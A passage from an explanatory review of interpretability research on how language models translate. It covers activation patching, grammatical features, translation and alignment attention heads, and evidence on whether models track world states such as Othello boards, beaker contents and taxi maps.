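| A prompt that asks the model to copy the English word | Best at first when the output is English; equal to the average or worse when it is Chinese or Russian |
| A prompt with the same two languages as the target prompt | As good as ordinary translation or worse |

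The average in the first row contains no states from the output language, so this experiment avoids the weakness in the earlier one. For French-to-English translation, for example, the average covers 42 language pairs.

The second row matters for the dispute about English because states taken from English had no advantage when the output was Chinese or Russian. If the shared representation of "mill" were simply the English word, those states should have been the best ones to insert, whatever the output language. But EuroLLM's training text was at most half English, a much smaller share than Llama-2's. Körner and colleagues also tested OLMo-2, which was trained on an English collection with some accidental text in other languages. In that model, states from English generally worked better than the average, but only when the output was English. How strongly a model's concepts lean towards English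 may depend on its training text.

Inserted concepts worked early in training, and there was little sign of a long earlier stage in which each language had its own concepts. However, the first saved version of EuroLLM had already trained on about 48 billion tokens, so such a stage could have ended before then. Results improved further in the last tenth of training, especially for languages with less text. By then the developers had added direct translations between languages other than English and raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4%, so it is hard to say which change helped.

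### Better translations or different choices

Körner and colleagues had native speakers check the answers. They found that some of the gains in accuracy after patching had causes other than the averaged state representing the concept better than the original word does.

French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". Without patching, the model sometimes translated it as "avocado" when the expected answer was "attorney". Patching switched the answer to "attorney". Spanish *mañana* similarly changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". The model could already translate these words, but a prompt with a single ambiguous word doesn't show which sense the test counts as correct. The average used in patching comes from languages that mostly use different words for lawyers and avocados, so it indicates the intended sense.

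In other cases, patching stopped the model from copying. It had repeated French *tour* as "tour", and after patching it wrote "tower". Both kinds of change may also explain part of the improvement Dumas and colleagues found, since they did not check individual answers in this way.

The switch from "avocado" to "attorney" still shows that the inserted state carries a sense and not just a spelling or a sound. But it is weaker evidence that combining languages makes a concept more accurate.

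Many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". Static embeddings lead to similar errors, such as confusing miles with kilometers, so these mistakes don't show that the shared concepts contain more than word associations do.

### Changing one feature at a time

Other researchers have tried to identify which part of a hidden state matters. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum:

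x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε.

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. The vector b is constant, and ε is whatever the sum leaves out. Training keeps most of the f's at zero, so only a few features are active at once and people can often interpret them. For instance, one might be active on plural nouns. A researcher can change one f without changing the rest of the hidden state.

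Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, did this for grammar in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained probes for properties such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages, then listed the 32 features that most influenced each probe. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature listed for at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy for Llama 3 to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

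Those figures show only what the probes rely on, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the model itself. They had it translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to an unusually high or low value. This often turned a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation, or a singular into a plural, and it rarely affected the other properties they tested. It did not work for every property, though, and they had to adjust the strength for each language and property. Extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense. A feature that strongly influenced a probe didn't always influence the translation.

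In 2025, researchers used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified separate groups of features for the word "small", for the request for an opposite, and for the language, and could change each of them independently:

- Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
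- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot".
- Replacing the features for one language with those for another changed the language of the answer.

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the researchers' simplified diagram for every language. The synonym replacement also needed about four times the normal activation to work, so this result is better evidence of what the model's later layers can respond to than of what normally happens in them.

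These researchers also found that the shared features for "large" promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones, as if English were the default output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise finds a representation that all languages share, which later layers turn into a particular language. It uses the term "pivot language" for this shared representation, not for English. Most of this evidence supports the view that models translate through concepts biased towards English, to a degree that varies by model.

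### What shared concepts say about the three accounts

Patching is evidence against the static-vector account. When researchers patch from a middle layer onwards, the static embeddings of *seelik* remain in place, yet the model writes *moulin*. The state that the first layers computed therefore determines the answer. If a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, that state also has to combine them, which a fixed vector for the last token cannot do.

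Experiments on isolated words can't fully rule out that the first layers act only as a rotation, moving each word's fixed vector into a space that all languages share. They contain no sentence that could change a word's meaning. But in probing experiments, Tang and colleagues found that the hidden state at an ambiguous noun encodes the noun's sense in its sentence. Together, these results strongly suggest that models translate with concept representations that they form in context. This matches the contextual-meaning account, including its prediction that transplanting a meaning into another run should change the translation.

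The world-model account gains much less support. "The miller bought the mill" and "The miller sold the mill" involve the same concept of a mill, but the miller owns it at the end of only the first. A state that produces *moulin* in French doesn't need to record who owns the mill, where it stands or whether it has burned down. The concept also doesn't meet Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be emergent, because anyone can identify it from the French word. A sentence's tense and number are closer to facts about a situation, but the source text usually marks them and the translation often does too.

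These results are stronger evidence for a world model under Søgaard's broader definition, which counts a large enough graph of concepts as one. A space where many languages share a concept of "mill" and "skirt" lies near "dress" could well be part of such a graph. Someone who accepts this definition can reasonably say that models translate with part of a world model. To show a world model under the stricter definition used here, an experiment would have to change the model's representation of who owns the mill, leave the concepts of miller and mill as they are, and find that the translation changes to match.

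## Which parts of a model carry sentence translation

A model can translate *seelik* by producing one French word, but to translate a sentence it also has to put the words in an order French allows and keep writing French until the end. Several groups have looked for the attention heads that make this possible, mostly by changing the output of one head at a time and measuring the effect on the translation.

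### Heads that matter for single words

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads matter when the model translates one word. They compared a prompt that asks for "cloud" in Chinese with one that has "Nothing" in place of the language's name. They then replaced each head's contribution with its contribution for the second prompt, and measured how much the score of the correct Chinese word changed.

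Fewer than 5% of the heads changed the score by more than 1%, and most of these were in layers 12 to 20 or the last two layers. Disabling them one after another caused a large drop in accuracy from English into Chinese, while disabling random heads changed it by at most 2%. Language pairs with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their important heads, and the two directions of one pair shared over 70%. This overlap is further evidence against a separate mechanism for each language pair.

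Source heads draw information from the word to be translated, indicator heads from the names of the languages and punctuation such as the colon, and positional heads mostly from neighbouring tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also trained 64 of the important heads on human translations. From English into Chinese, this raised the score on full sentences from 17.0 to 30.7 BLEU, slightly more than training the whole model (30.3). But training an equally large random part of the model raised the score to 26.4, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on finding the right heads. They also acknowledge that they used only single words to search for the heads.

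### Two ways to spoil a prompt

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended the search to sentences. Their normal prompt for English to French contains five English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a sixth English sentence. It has no instruction, so the model can only infer the task from the examples. The researchers then spoil the examples in two ways and leave the sixth sentence as it was:

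- They replace the French translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages, such as Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. The examples still show that the answer should mean the same as the English sentence, but no longer show which language to use.
- They replace the translations with unrelated French sentences. The examples still show that the answer should be in French, but no longer that it should be a translation.

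With a single word, the researchers can simply check the next token. A translated sentence has many tokens, and the spoiled examples may affect only some of them. Lasnier and colleagues therefore feed the model the correct translation up to each position and compare its predictions after the normal prompt, P, with those after the spoiled prompt, Q. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

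D(P‖Q) = the sum over all tokens x of P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

and choose the position where it is largest.

Suppose a translation begins *Le chat* ("The cat"). The model might give *Le* a probability of 0.9 after the normal prompt and 0.2 after the prompt with mixed languages. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. After *Le*, the text is clearly in French, so the probabilities of *chat* might be 0.9 and 0.8, which gives a divergence of 0.04. The method would then choose the first token. In practice, always choosing the first token identified much the same heads.

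At the chosen position, the researchers run the spoiled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average output over many normal prompts. The head's importance is

Δ = log p(correct token, with the replacement) − log p(correct token, without it).

A head with a large Δ after the first kind of spoiling is a "language head". The paper calls heads with a large Δ after the second kind "translation heads", but "meaning heads" is a clearer name, since both groups contribute to translation.

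Lasnier and colleagues studied models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They covered translation in both directions between English and ten other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof. Only five to ten attention heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were mostly the same ones in every direction. One example in the prompt was enough to find them.

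The language heads and meaning heads are largely different. When the top 5% of each kind were compared in Gemma-3-12B, about 23% of the language heads were also meaning heads (a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one). Two random sets of this size would share about 5% of their heads, so the overlap is larger than chance would predict.

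*Focusing on Language* also supports the idea of language heads, using a different method. It scores attention heads by their importance for processing each language, and finds that some matter for particular languages and others for languages in general.

### Steering and removing the heads

If these heads encode the task of translating into French, adding their output should make the model translate without examples or an instruction. To test this, Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B only an English sentence, marked as a question, and a blank answer. They turned each selected head's average output into a steering vector and added it to the hidden state for every token the model generated.

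Steering with 1% of the language heads and 1% of the meaning heads matched or outperformed a written instruction to translate. From English into the other ten languages, steering averaged 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 on MetricX, a neural measure of translation errors from 0 to 25 (lower is better). Prompts with five example translations scored 37.5 and 4.1. The five-example scores also include translation into English, which is usually easier, so the true gap may be smaller.

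Steering with only one group of heads worked much less well. With only the meaning heads, the model often translated an English sentence correctly but into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With only the language heads, it sometimes answered *Vrai* ("True") and stopped. The five examples the paper prints for each group only partly fit this pattern. Two of the outputs from the meaning heads are in French, and three from the language heads are good French translations. A model that has to answer an English sentence in French may often translate it anyway.

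The researchers also set the heads' outputs to zero while the model followed a written instruction. In translation from English, removing 1% of the language heads made BLEU collapse because the model no longer kept to the target language. One translation about carbon emissions began in French, switched to Spanish for "carbon dioxide" and ended in English. When the researchers removed meaning heads, BLEU declined more slowly. The model repeated the English source or left things out of the French. It reduced two sentences about science and the scientific method to one saying that science aims to understand the world around us.

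The pattern reversed for translation into English. Removing meaning heads did severe damage, removing language heads did less, and the output stayed in English either way. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is the model's default because it dominates the training text, so the model needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages. Removing random heads had much less effect in both directions.

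### An instruction to preserve meaning

The experiments in *Translation Heads* probably did not find where the model stores the meaning of a sentence, even though the model needs the heads they identified to preserve that meaning. The normal and spoiled prompts contain the same sentence to translate, so its meaning is available to the model in both. The prompts differ only in whether their examples show that the answer should be a translation.

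The replacement is also an average over many prompts about different things. If a head's output encoded that Britain had blockaded Germany in one prompt and that some mice had recovered from diabetes in another, the average would blur both facts. A head that carried only such facts would therefore have a low Δ, so the search can find only heads whose average output is useful for any sentence.

The steering results support the same conclusion. The same vectors were used for all 1,012 test sentences, so they can't describe what a particular sentence is about, such as the blockade or the mice. Meaning vectors from one pair of languages also worked about as well for another. The cosine similarity between meaning vectors from different translation directions was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, while their similarity to the same head's average output on ordinary web text was close to zero.

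Lasnier and colleagues also checked which tokens the vectors favour, much as the logit lens does. In Gemma-3-4B, the language vector for French favours "French", "Quebec" and *à*, and the one for Swahili "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The meaning vectors favour a jumble of tokens, including "Pérez", "Pokémon", "impactful" and fragments of Russian. This jumble is hard to interpret, but it would be a strange way to represent a sentence's content. All this suggests that the vectors carry something like an instruction to write a sentence with the same meaning as the source.

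The removal results are less conclusive, because setting a head to zero deletes both its average output and whatever it contributes for a particular sentence. When the model omits from its translation that the scientific method guides most research, it may have lost either the instruction to translate everything or some of the source's content. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero would help distinguish these explanations. If translations stayed good, the model would need only the average output from that head.

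### Heads that link source and output words

If the meaning heads mostly carry an instruction, other parts of the model must bring in the words to be translated. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, identified heads that seem to do this. They link each token of the translation to the matching source token. When the model writes *chat*, for example, such a head draws mainly on "cat".

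Researchers can find these heads using sentence pairs in which the matching words are known. They score each head by how often its strongest attention falls on the right source token. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes this method and reuses it in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system uses the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair. These heads give only about 17% of their attention to the source text and 81% to other parts of the prompt, so the system uses only how that 17% is divided among the source tokens.

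Liu and colleagues found a small number of alignment heads in every model they studied. These heads were largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. During training, the number of alignment heads rose quickly, levelled off and later fell.

An earlier paper, *Salute the Classic* (2024), found no such links when it averaged the attention over all 32 layers of a translation model built on Llama 2. While the model translated a German sentence as "Today, I'm going to the park", every English token generally attended to the same German token, *in*. The two findings are compatible, because averaging over hundreds of heads can hide the few that align words.

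Different methods also identify different heads. Lasnier and colleagues analysed the same model as Zhang and colleagues, and found that four of the five heads Zhang and colleagues had ranked highest for English to Chinese were language heads. The top-ranked head had almost no effect by their measure. They also did not find the alignment heads of Liu and colleagues, which they attribute to the different aims of the two searches. Averaging probably explains much of this, because an alignment head brings in "cat" for one token and "blockade" for another, so its average output is of little use for any particular word.

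Alignment heads thus come closer to carrying the content of a sentence, but attention shows only where information comes from. When a model translates "She left the company in a strong position" into French, an alignment head should point to "left" whether the right verb is *laissé* (the company was in a strong position) or *quitté* (she was). The information that decides between them could be in the hidden state at "left", if earlier text showed which of them was rich, or it could come through another head.

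### A green car and a red chair

Word order is also a problem for a model that links words one by one. The adjective comes before the noun in English ("the green car") but after it in French (*la voiture verte*). *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses activation patching to find out when a model determines this order.

In one example, the target prompt is to translate "I saw the green car" into French, and it ends with the start of the translation, *J'ai vu la*. The next word should be *voiture* ("car"). The source prompt is to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, and it ends with *Ik zag de*. Dutch puts the adjective before the noun, so the next word should be *rode* ("red"). The researchers insert the hidden state from the Dutch prompt into the French prompt, one layer at a time. The two prompts differ in word order, language and concept, so the model's next word shows which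 of these the inserted state has changed. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Layer patched | Next word | Word order | Language | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | *voiture* | Noun first | French | Green car |
| 14–16 | *verte* | Adjective first | French | Green car |
| 17–18 | *groene* | Adjective first | Dutch | Green car |
| 19 onwards | *rode* | Adjective first | Dutch | Red chair |

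The answer *verte* is the most informative because it is wrong for both prompts. At layer 14, the inserted state makes the model write an adjective next, but doesn't yet change the language or the concept. Later layers still get "green" from the English sentence and French from the rest of the prompt. When the state is inserted at later layers, the language changes before the concept, as Dumas and colleagues found for single words in Llama 2. One simple explanation is that the state at layer 14 indicates which source word to translate next, "green" or "car". Alignment heads could then attend to that word, though no one has tested this connection.

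The logit lens gives similar results. When Llama 3 translates "I saw the red apple" from German into French, its middle layers favour the English word "apple" over "red", but they favour "red" when it translates from French into German. These words look English, but they already follow the word order of the target language. The model therefore doesn't seem to compose an English phrase and then translate it, since that phrase would start with "red" in both cases.

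*Separating Syntax from Language* tests this on three sets of short sentences:

- 197 sentences with an adjective and a noun, in eight languages. French, Italian and Vietnamese put the noun first, and the other five put the adjective first.
- 154 sentences such as "the woman closes the window", in five languages. Japanese and Turkish put the object before the verb.
- 31 sentences such as "the teacher has to sleep", in four languages. Turkish puts "has to" after "sleep".

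The researchers ran these experiments on Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and the much smaller mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), whose training text has no dominant language. They averaged the results over all language combinations. The next table shows the largest rise in the probability of the word that patching should produce, and the layer where it occurred.

| Sentences and model | New order only | New order and language | New order, language and concept |
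|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun: Llama 3 | 0.09 (layer 14) | 0.21 (layer 16) | 0.55 (layer 25) |
| Adjective and noun: Aya Expanse | 0.10 (layer 11) | 0.52 (layer 19) | 0.65 (layer 31) |
| Adjective and noun: mGPT | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (layer 12) | 0.23 (layer 19) |
| Verb and object: Llama 3 | 0.08 (layer 14) | 0.11 (layer 14) | 0.31 (layer 27) |
| Verb and object: Aya Expanse | 0.07 (layer 15) | 0.27 (layer 16) | 0.41 (layer 29) |
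| Verb and object: mGPT | 0.00 (layer 7) | 0.04 (layer 12) | 0.09 (layer 19) |
| "Has to": Llama 3 | 0.05 (layer 15) | 0.19 (layer 16) | 0.57 (layer 31) |
| "Has to": Aya Expanse | 0.06 (layer 18) | 0.37 (layer 19) | 0.63 (layer 29) |
| "Has to": mGPT | 0.00 (layer 7) | 0.07 (layer 12) | 0.35 (layer 23) |

In eight of the nine rows, word order changes in an earlier layer than language, and language in an earlier layer than concept. The exception is Llama 3 on verbs and objects, where order and language both change at layer 14. The effect of order alone is small, between 0.05 and 0.10 in the two larger models and close to zero in mGPT. Even random variation has a maximum in some layer, so the three mGPT rows are hardly evidence that order comes first. Without them, the pattern holds in five of six rows.

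The pattern may also depend on the sentences being artificial. In a trial with 27 sentences that were more natural, Llama 3 did not show a separate stage for word order, though according to the paper this is too few sentences for firm conclusions.

In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single head has an unusually strong influence on word order. Replacing its output with its average output for a different target language changed little when both languages had the same word order. When the orders differed, the replacement shifted the probabilities slightly towards the other language's word order, but not towards its words. mGPT again differs, with several heads contributing to the effect.

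### A word-by-word translator with better parts

A defender of the static-vector account could try to accept all of this and argue that one head might set the language, another the word order and a third the word to translate next, while a map between fixed vectors supplies the translation. The model would then be the old word-by-word dictionary with a much better way of ordering its output. Lample and colleagues found that ideal reordering roughly doubled such a dictionary's score from French into English, so ordering matters a lot to translation quality.

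But that gives up much of the account, which says that a simple map is enough for translation, because these heads do much of the translating in the middle and later layers. The experiments on heads don't test ambiguous words, but Tang and colleagues' probes are already evidence against a single fixed translation for words like "bank". A lookup in fixed vectors therefore can't explain how these models translate sentences.

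The contextual-meaning account fits the results well. A model can compute the meaning of each word in context, use alignment heads to bring in the right meaning, and use other heads to determine its position and language. The account needs only a small addition to explain how a model represents the task.

None of these results requires a world model, but they are weak evidence against one. Choosing between *voiture* and *verte* depends on French grammar, and both the car and its colour appear in the English sentence. The experiments would give the same results if the model also kept a detailed record of who saw the car and where it was.

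## Whether models track the situation a text describes

To test whether a model tracks who is where and what has happened, researchers need texts for which they know the situation at every point. Board games are convenient because the list of moves determines the position of every piece. Short invented stories are closer to ordinary language. In both cases, researchers can read the situation from the model's hidden states, edit those states to represent a different situation, and check whether the output changes to match.

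### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may flip several times, so the list of squares played so far doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

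In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill, and its training data contained no boards or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

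Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% when the probe was used on an untrained transformer.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black. Suppose it does this with a number that is +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this number by another that records whose turn it is, and a linear function can't multiply two inputs together. When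 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes were right for up to 99.6% of squares.

Both groups also changed the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the hidden states in small steps until the probe's output for that square switched to the other colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every missing or extra move as an error. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the hidden states.

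| Change to the board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can produce | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour, by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears, by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The Othello network is the clearest case of a world model in the strict sense. Its hidden states map simply onto the board, and its moves depend on them. Edits to those states also worked for boards that can't occur in any game, so the network can't have been looking up moves for familiar positions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and report that all of them learned the layout of the board, with similar features.

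The network's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probe first reads the whole board correctly with the layer where the logit lens first gives the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a rule of thumb about the square's neighbours may be enough. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both the board and a rule of thumb.

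The training games also affect what a network learns. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that this copy usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. It also failed immediately when it had to continue from moves it hadn't chosen. The copy trained on random games passed both tests.

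### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas ran a similar test on English text in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). One set of texts describes the contents of several beakers (for example, the first has two units of green liquid), then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other set comes from text-based games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is now empty, though no sentence mentions this.

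The models were BART and T5, which had already been trained on ordinary text and were then trained further to continue these texts. In both models, the encoder's attention heads can draw on later words as well as earlier ones, so the hidden states at a beaker's opening description can reflect what happens to the beaker afterwards. A linear probe predicted the final situation from the hidden states at each beaker's description or, in the games, at each mention of an object. The table shows how often the probe got every fact right about one object, and about the whole situation.

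| Method | Beakers: one object | Beakers: whole situation | Games: one object | Games: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

For single beakers, the probe was only about 11 points better than the same probe on an untrained network, so T5 tracks the liquids rather poorly. The advantage is much clearer in the games, and most of it comes from the original training on ordinary text, since T5 still reached 94.3% for single objects there without the extra training.

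The intervention by Li and colleagues is more informative. They wrote two texts with the same opening description, one ending with the first beaker being emptied and the other with the second. They ran the first text through the encoder, but replaced the hidden states at the second beaker's opening description with those from the other text. The words there are identical in both texts, so the states can differ only because of what happens later. If these states record the beaker's contents, the model should continue as if both beakers were empty.

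After the edit, 75.4% of T5's continuations made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The edit changed the situation represented but not the words at the edited positions, and the continuations more often fit the new situation.

Both texts use the word "drain" to describe emptying a beaker, so the inserted states might record that somebody drained this beaker rather than that it is empty. Texts in which someone drains the beaker and then refills it would distinguish these possibilities. The models had also trained on this kind of artificial text, so they may have learned to track beakers only because of that training.

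### Cups above tables

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied how a small Llama 3.2 model represents descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the described relation almost perfectly, but this shows little, because the sentence contains the word "above". A more informative result came from reducing the model's vectors for these relations to a few dimensions. The vector for "above and right" then pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right", with an average cosine of 0.99 over four such combinations. In the full hidden states the cosine was only 0.40, so most of what the model represents about these phrases lies outside those few dimensions.

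They also added a steering vector for a chosen direction to the hidden state and asked the model where the object was. They ran 100 trials for each direction.

| Direction added | Answers that matched it |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Overall, 74.3% of the answers matched, but the researchers added the vector at the last token, just before the model named the direction. A vector that only made the word "left" more likely would have produced the same result, even if it moved nothing in a represented scene. The Othello edits avoid this problem because researchers changed the colour of one square and the network then predicted legal moves on other squares. A comparable test would move the cup from above the table to below it and then ask the model what gets wet when the cup leaks.

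### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "NW". One model trained on shortest routes, another on nearly shortest routes and the third on random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the models generated followed real streets, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Probes identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

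The researchers then checked whether the models were consistent. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 on this test and the other two scored 0.10 or less. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors wouldn't explain this, since adding errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one.

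Finally, they introduced detours by giving each of the model's turns some chance of being replaced with a random legal one. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

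The collapse that Quanta Magazine reported occurred in the models trained on efficient routes, while the model trained on random walks performed well until detours were very frequent.

A program can predict almost perfectly without a model of the world, as a simple game shows. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is already full. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has completely recovered the rules if it has exactly the right set of possible next tokens in every situation. But a model that is almost always right may still be far from recovering them, because the situations that would reveal its mistakes may be rare.

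Most English sentences have an acceptable French translation that doesn't depend on details of the situation, such as who has the money or which container is empty. A model that keeps no record of the situation could therefore score very well on ordinary text, and its failures would appear only on unusual sentences.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they gave general-purpose language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined all the seats. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, scoring only 0.21 for consistency. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The results still show that a model can solve a task in words without treating equivalent descriptions as equivalent.

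### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately, even in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's mechanics. But the forces it predicted were wrong, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one part of the data to another.

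This is good evidence that the network didn't learn a general law. It is weaker evidence that the network doesn't track the planets, since Kepler described their orbits accurately before Newton explained them. On the scale Mitchell takes from Andreas, the network could be an orrery without being a simulator.

Their result for Othello matters more for translation. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and looked at its labels for new ones. A network that generalises from the board should satisfy two conditions:

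- Games that lead to the same board get the same label.
- Games that lead to different boards often get different labels.

The networks tended instead to group boards that had the same legal next moves. This suggests that they rely most on the facts about a situation that affect the next token. If translation models are similar, they may keep track of who is rich only when it changes a word.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call the evidence for world models "at best mixed". Mullainathan and Rambachan also worked on both studies led by Vafa, so this assessment is not independent of those studies.

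### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenge the best-known of these results in a September 2026 preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*. Using the taxi model trained on random walks, they averaged the hidden states for each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. In layer 18, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

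To test whether the model uses its directions for intersections, the researchers took pairs of intersections from which different turns lead to the same destination. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the one for the other intersection. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would be right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8% of trials when the researchers used random intersections. The model also represents many of the streets. When the researchers inserted the direction for an intersection and gave the model a turn, the direction that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets.

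Beckmann and colleagues trace the route errors that imply an impossible map to the way the model stores intersections. It represents more than 4,500 of them in a small part of its hidden states, so their directions overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model chooses a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. Such states made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the rides in the test.

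To test their explanation, the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The results support the explanation, but 0.69 is far from 1, so either the repair is incomplete or something else is also wrong.

Their defence also covers only models trained on random walks. The original criticism still holds for the models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, in which the same method reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. The remaining dispute is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues require a model to generate exactly the valid sequences, whereas the 2025 definition by Li and colleagues concerns the hidden states and whether the output depends on them. The random-walk model largely meets the second definition but not the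 first.

The directions for the intersections are also grouped by which turns are legal, and 91% of them are closest to the average of their own group. A model can therefore have both a detailed map and a preference for legal next moves, like the one Vafa and colleagues found in Othello.

So a model that translates a pronoun wrongly may still have a record of the situation but apply it badly. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form a representation from their input text and still fail to use it.

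### Changing the situation while a model translates

Building on the beaker experiment, researchers could test the world-model account on translation by changing the situation represented in the hidden states while keeping the English text the same.

The trophy and the suitcase are awkward for this purpose. One would like to make the model represent the suitcase, and not the trophy, as the object at fault, and see whether *il* becomes *elle*. But the obvious source for the new hidden states is the sentence with "small", and those states would carry the meaning of "small" along with the situation. It is better to let an earlier sentence set up the situation, as in these two texts:

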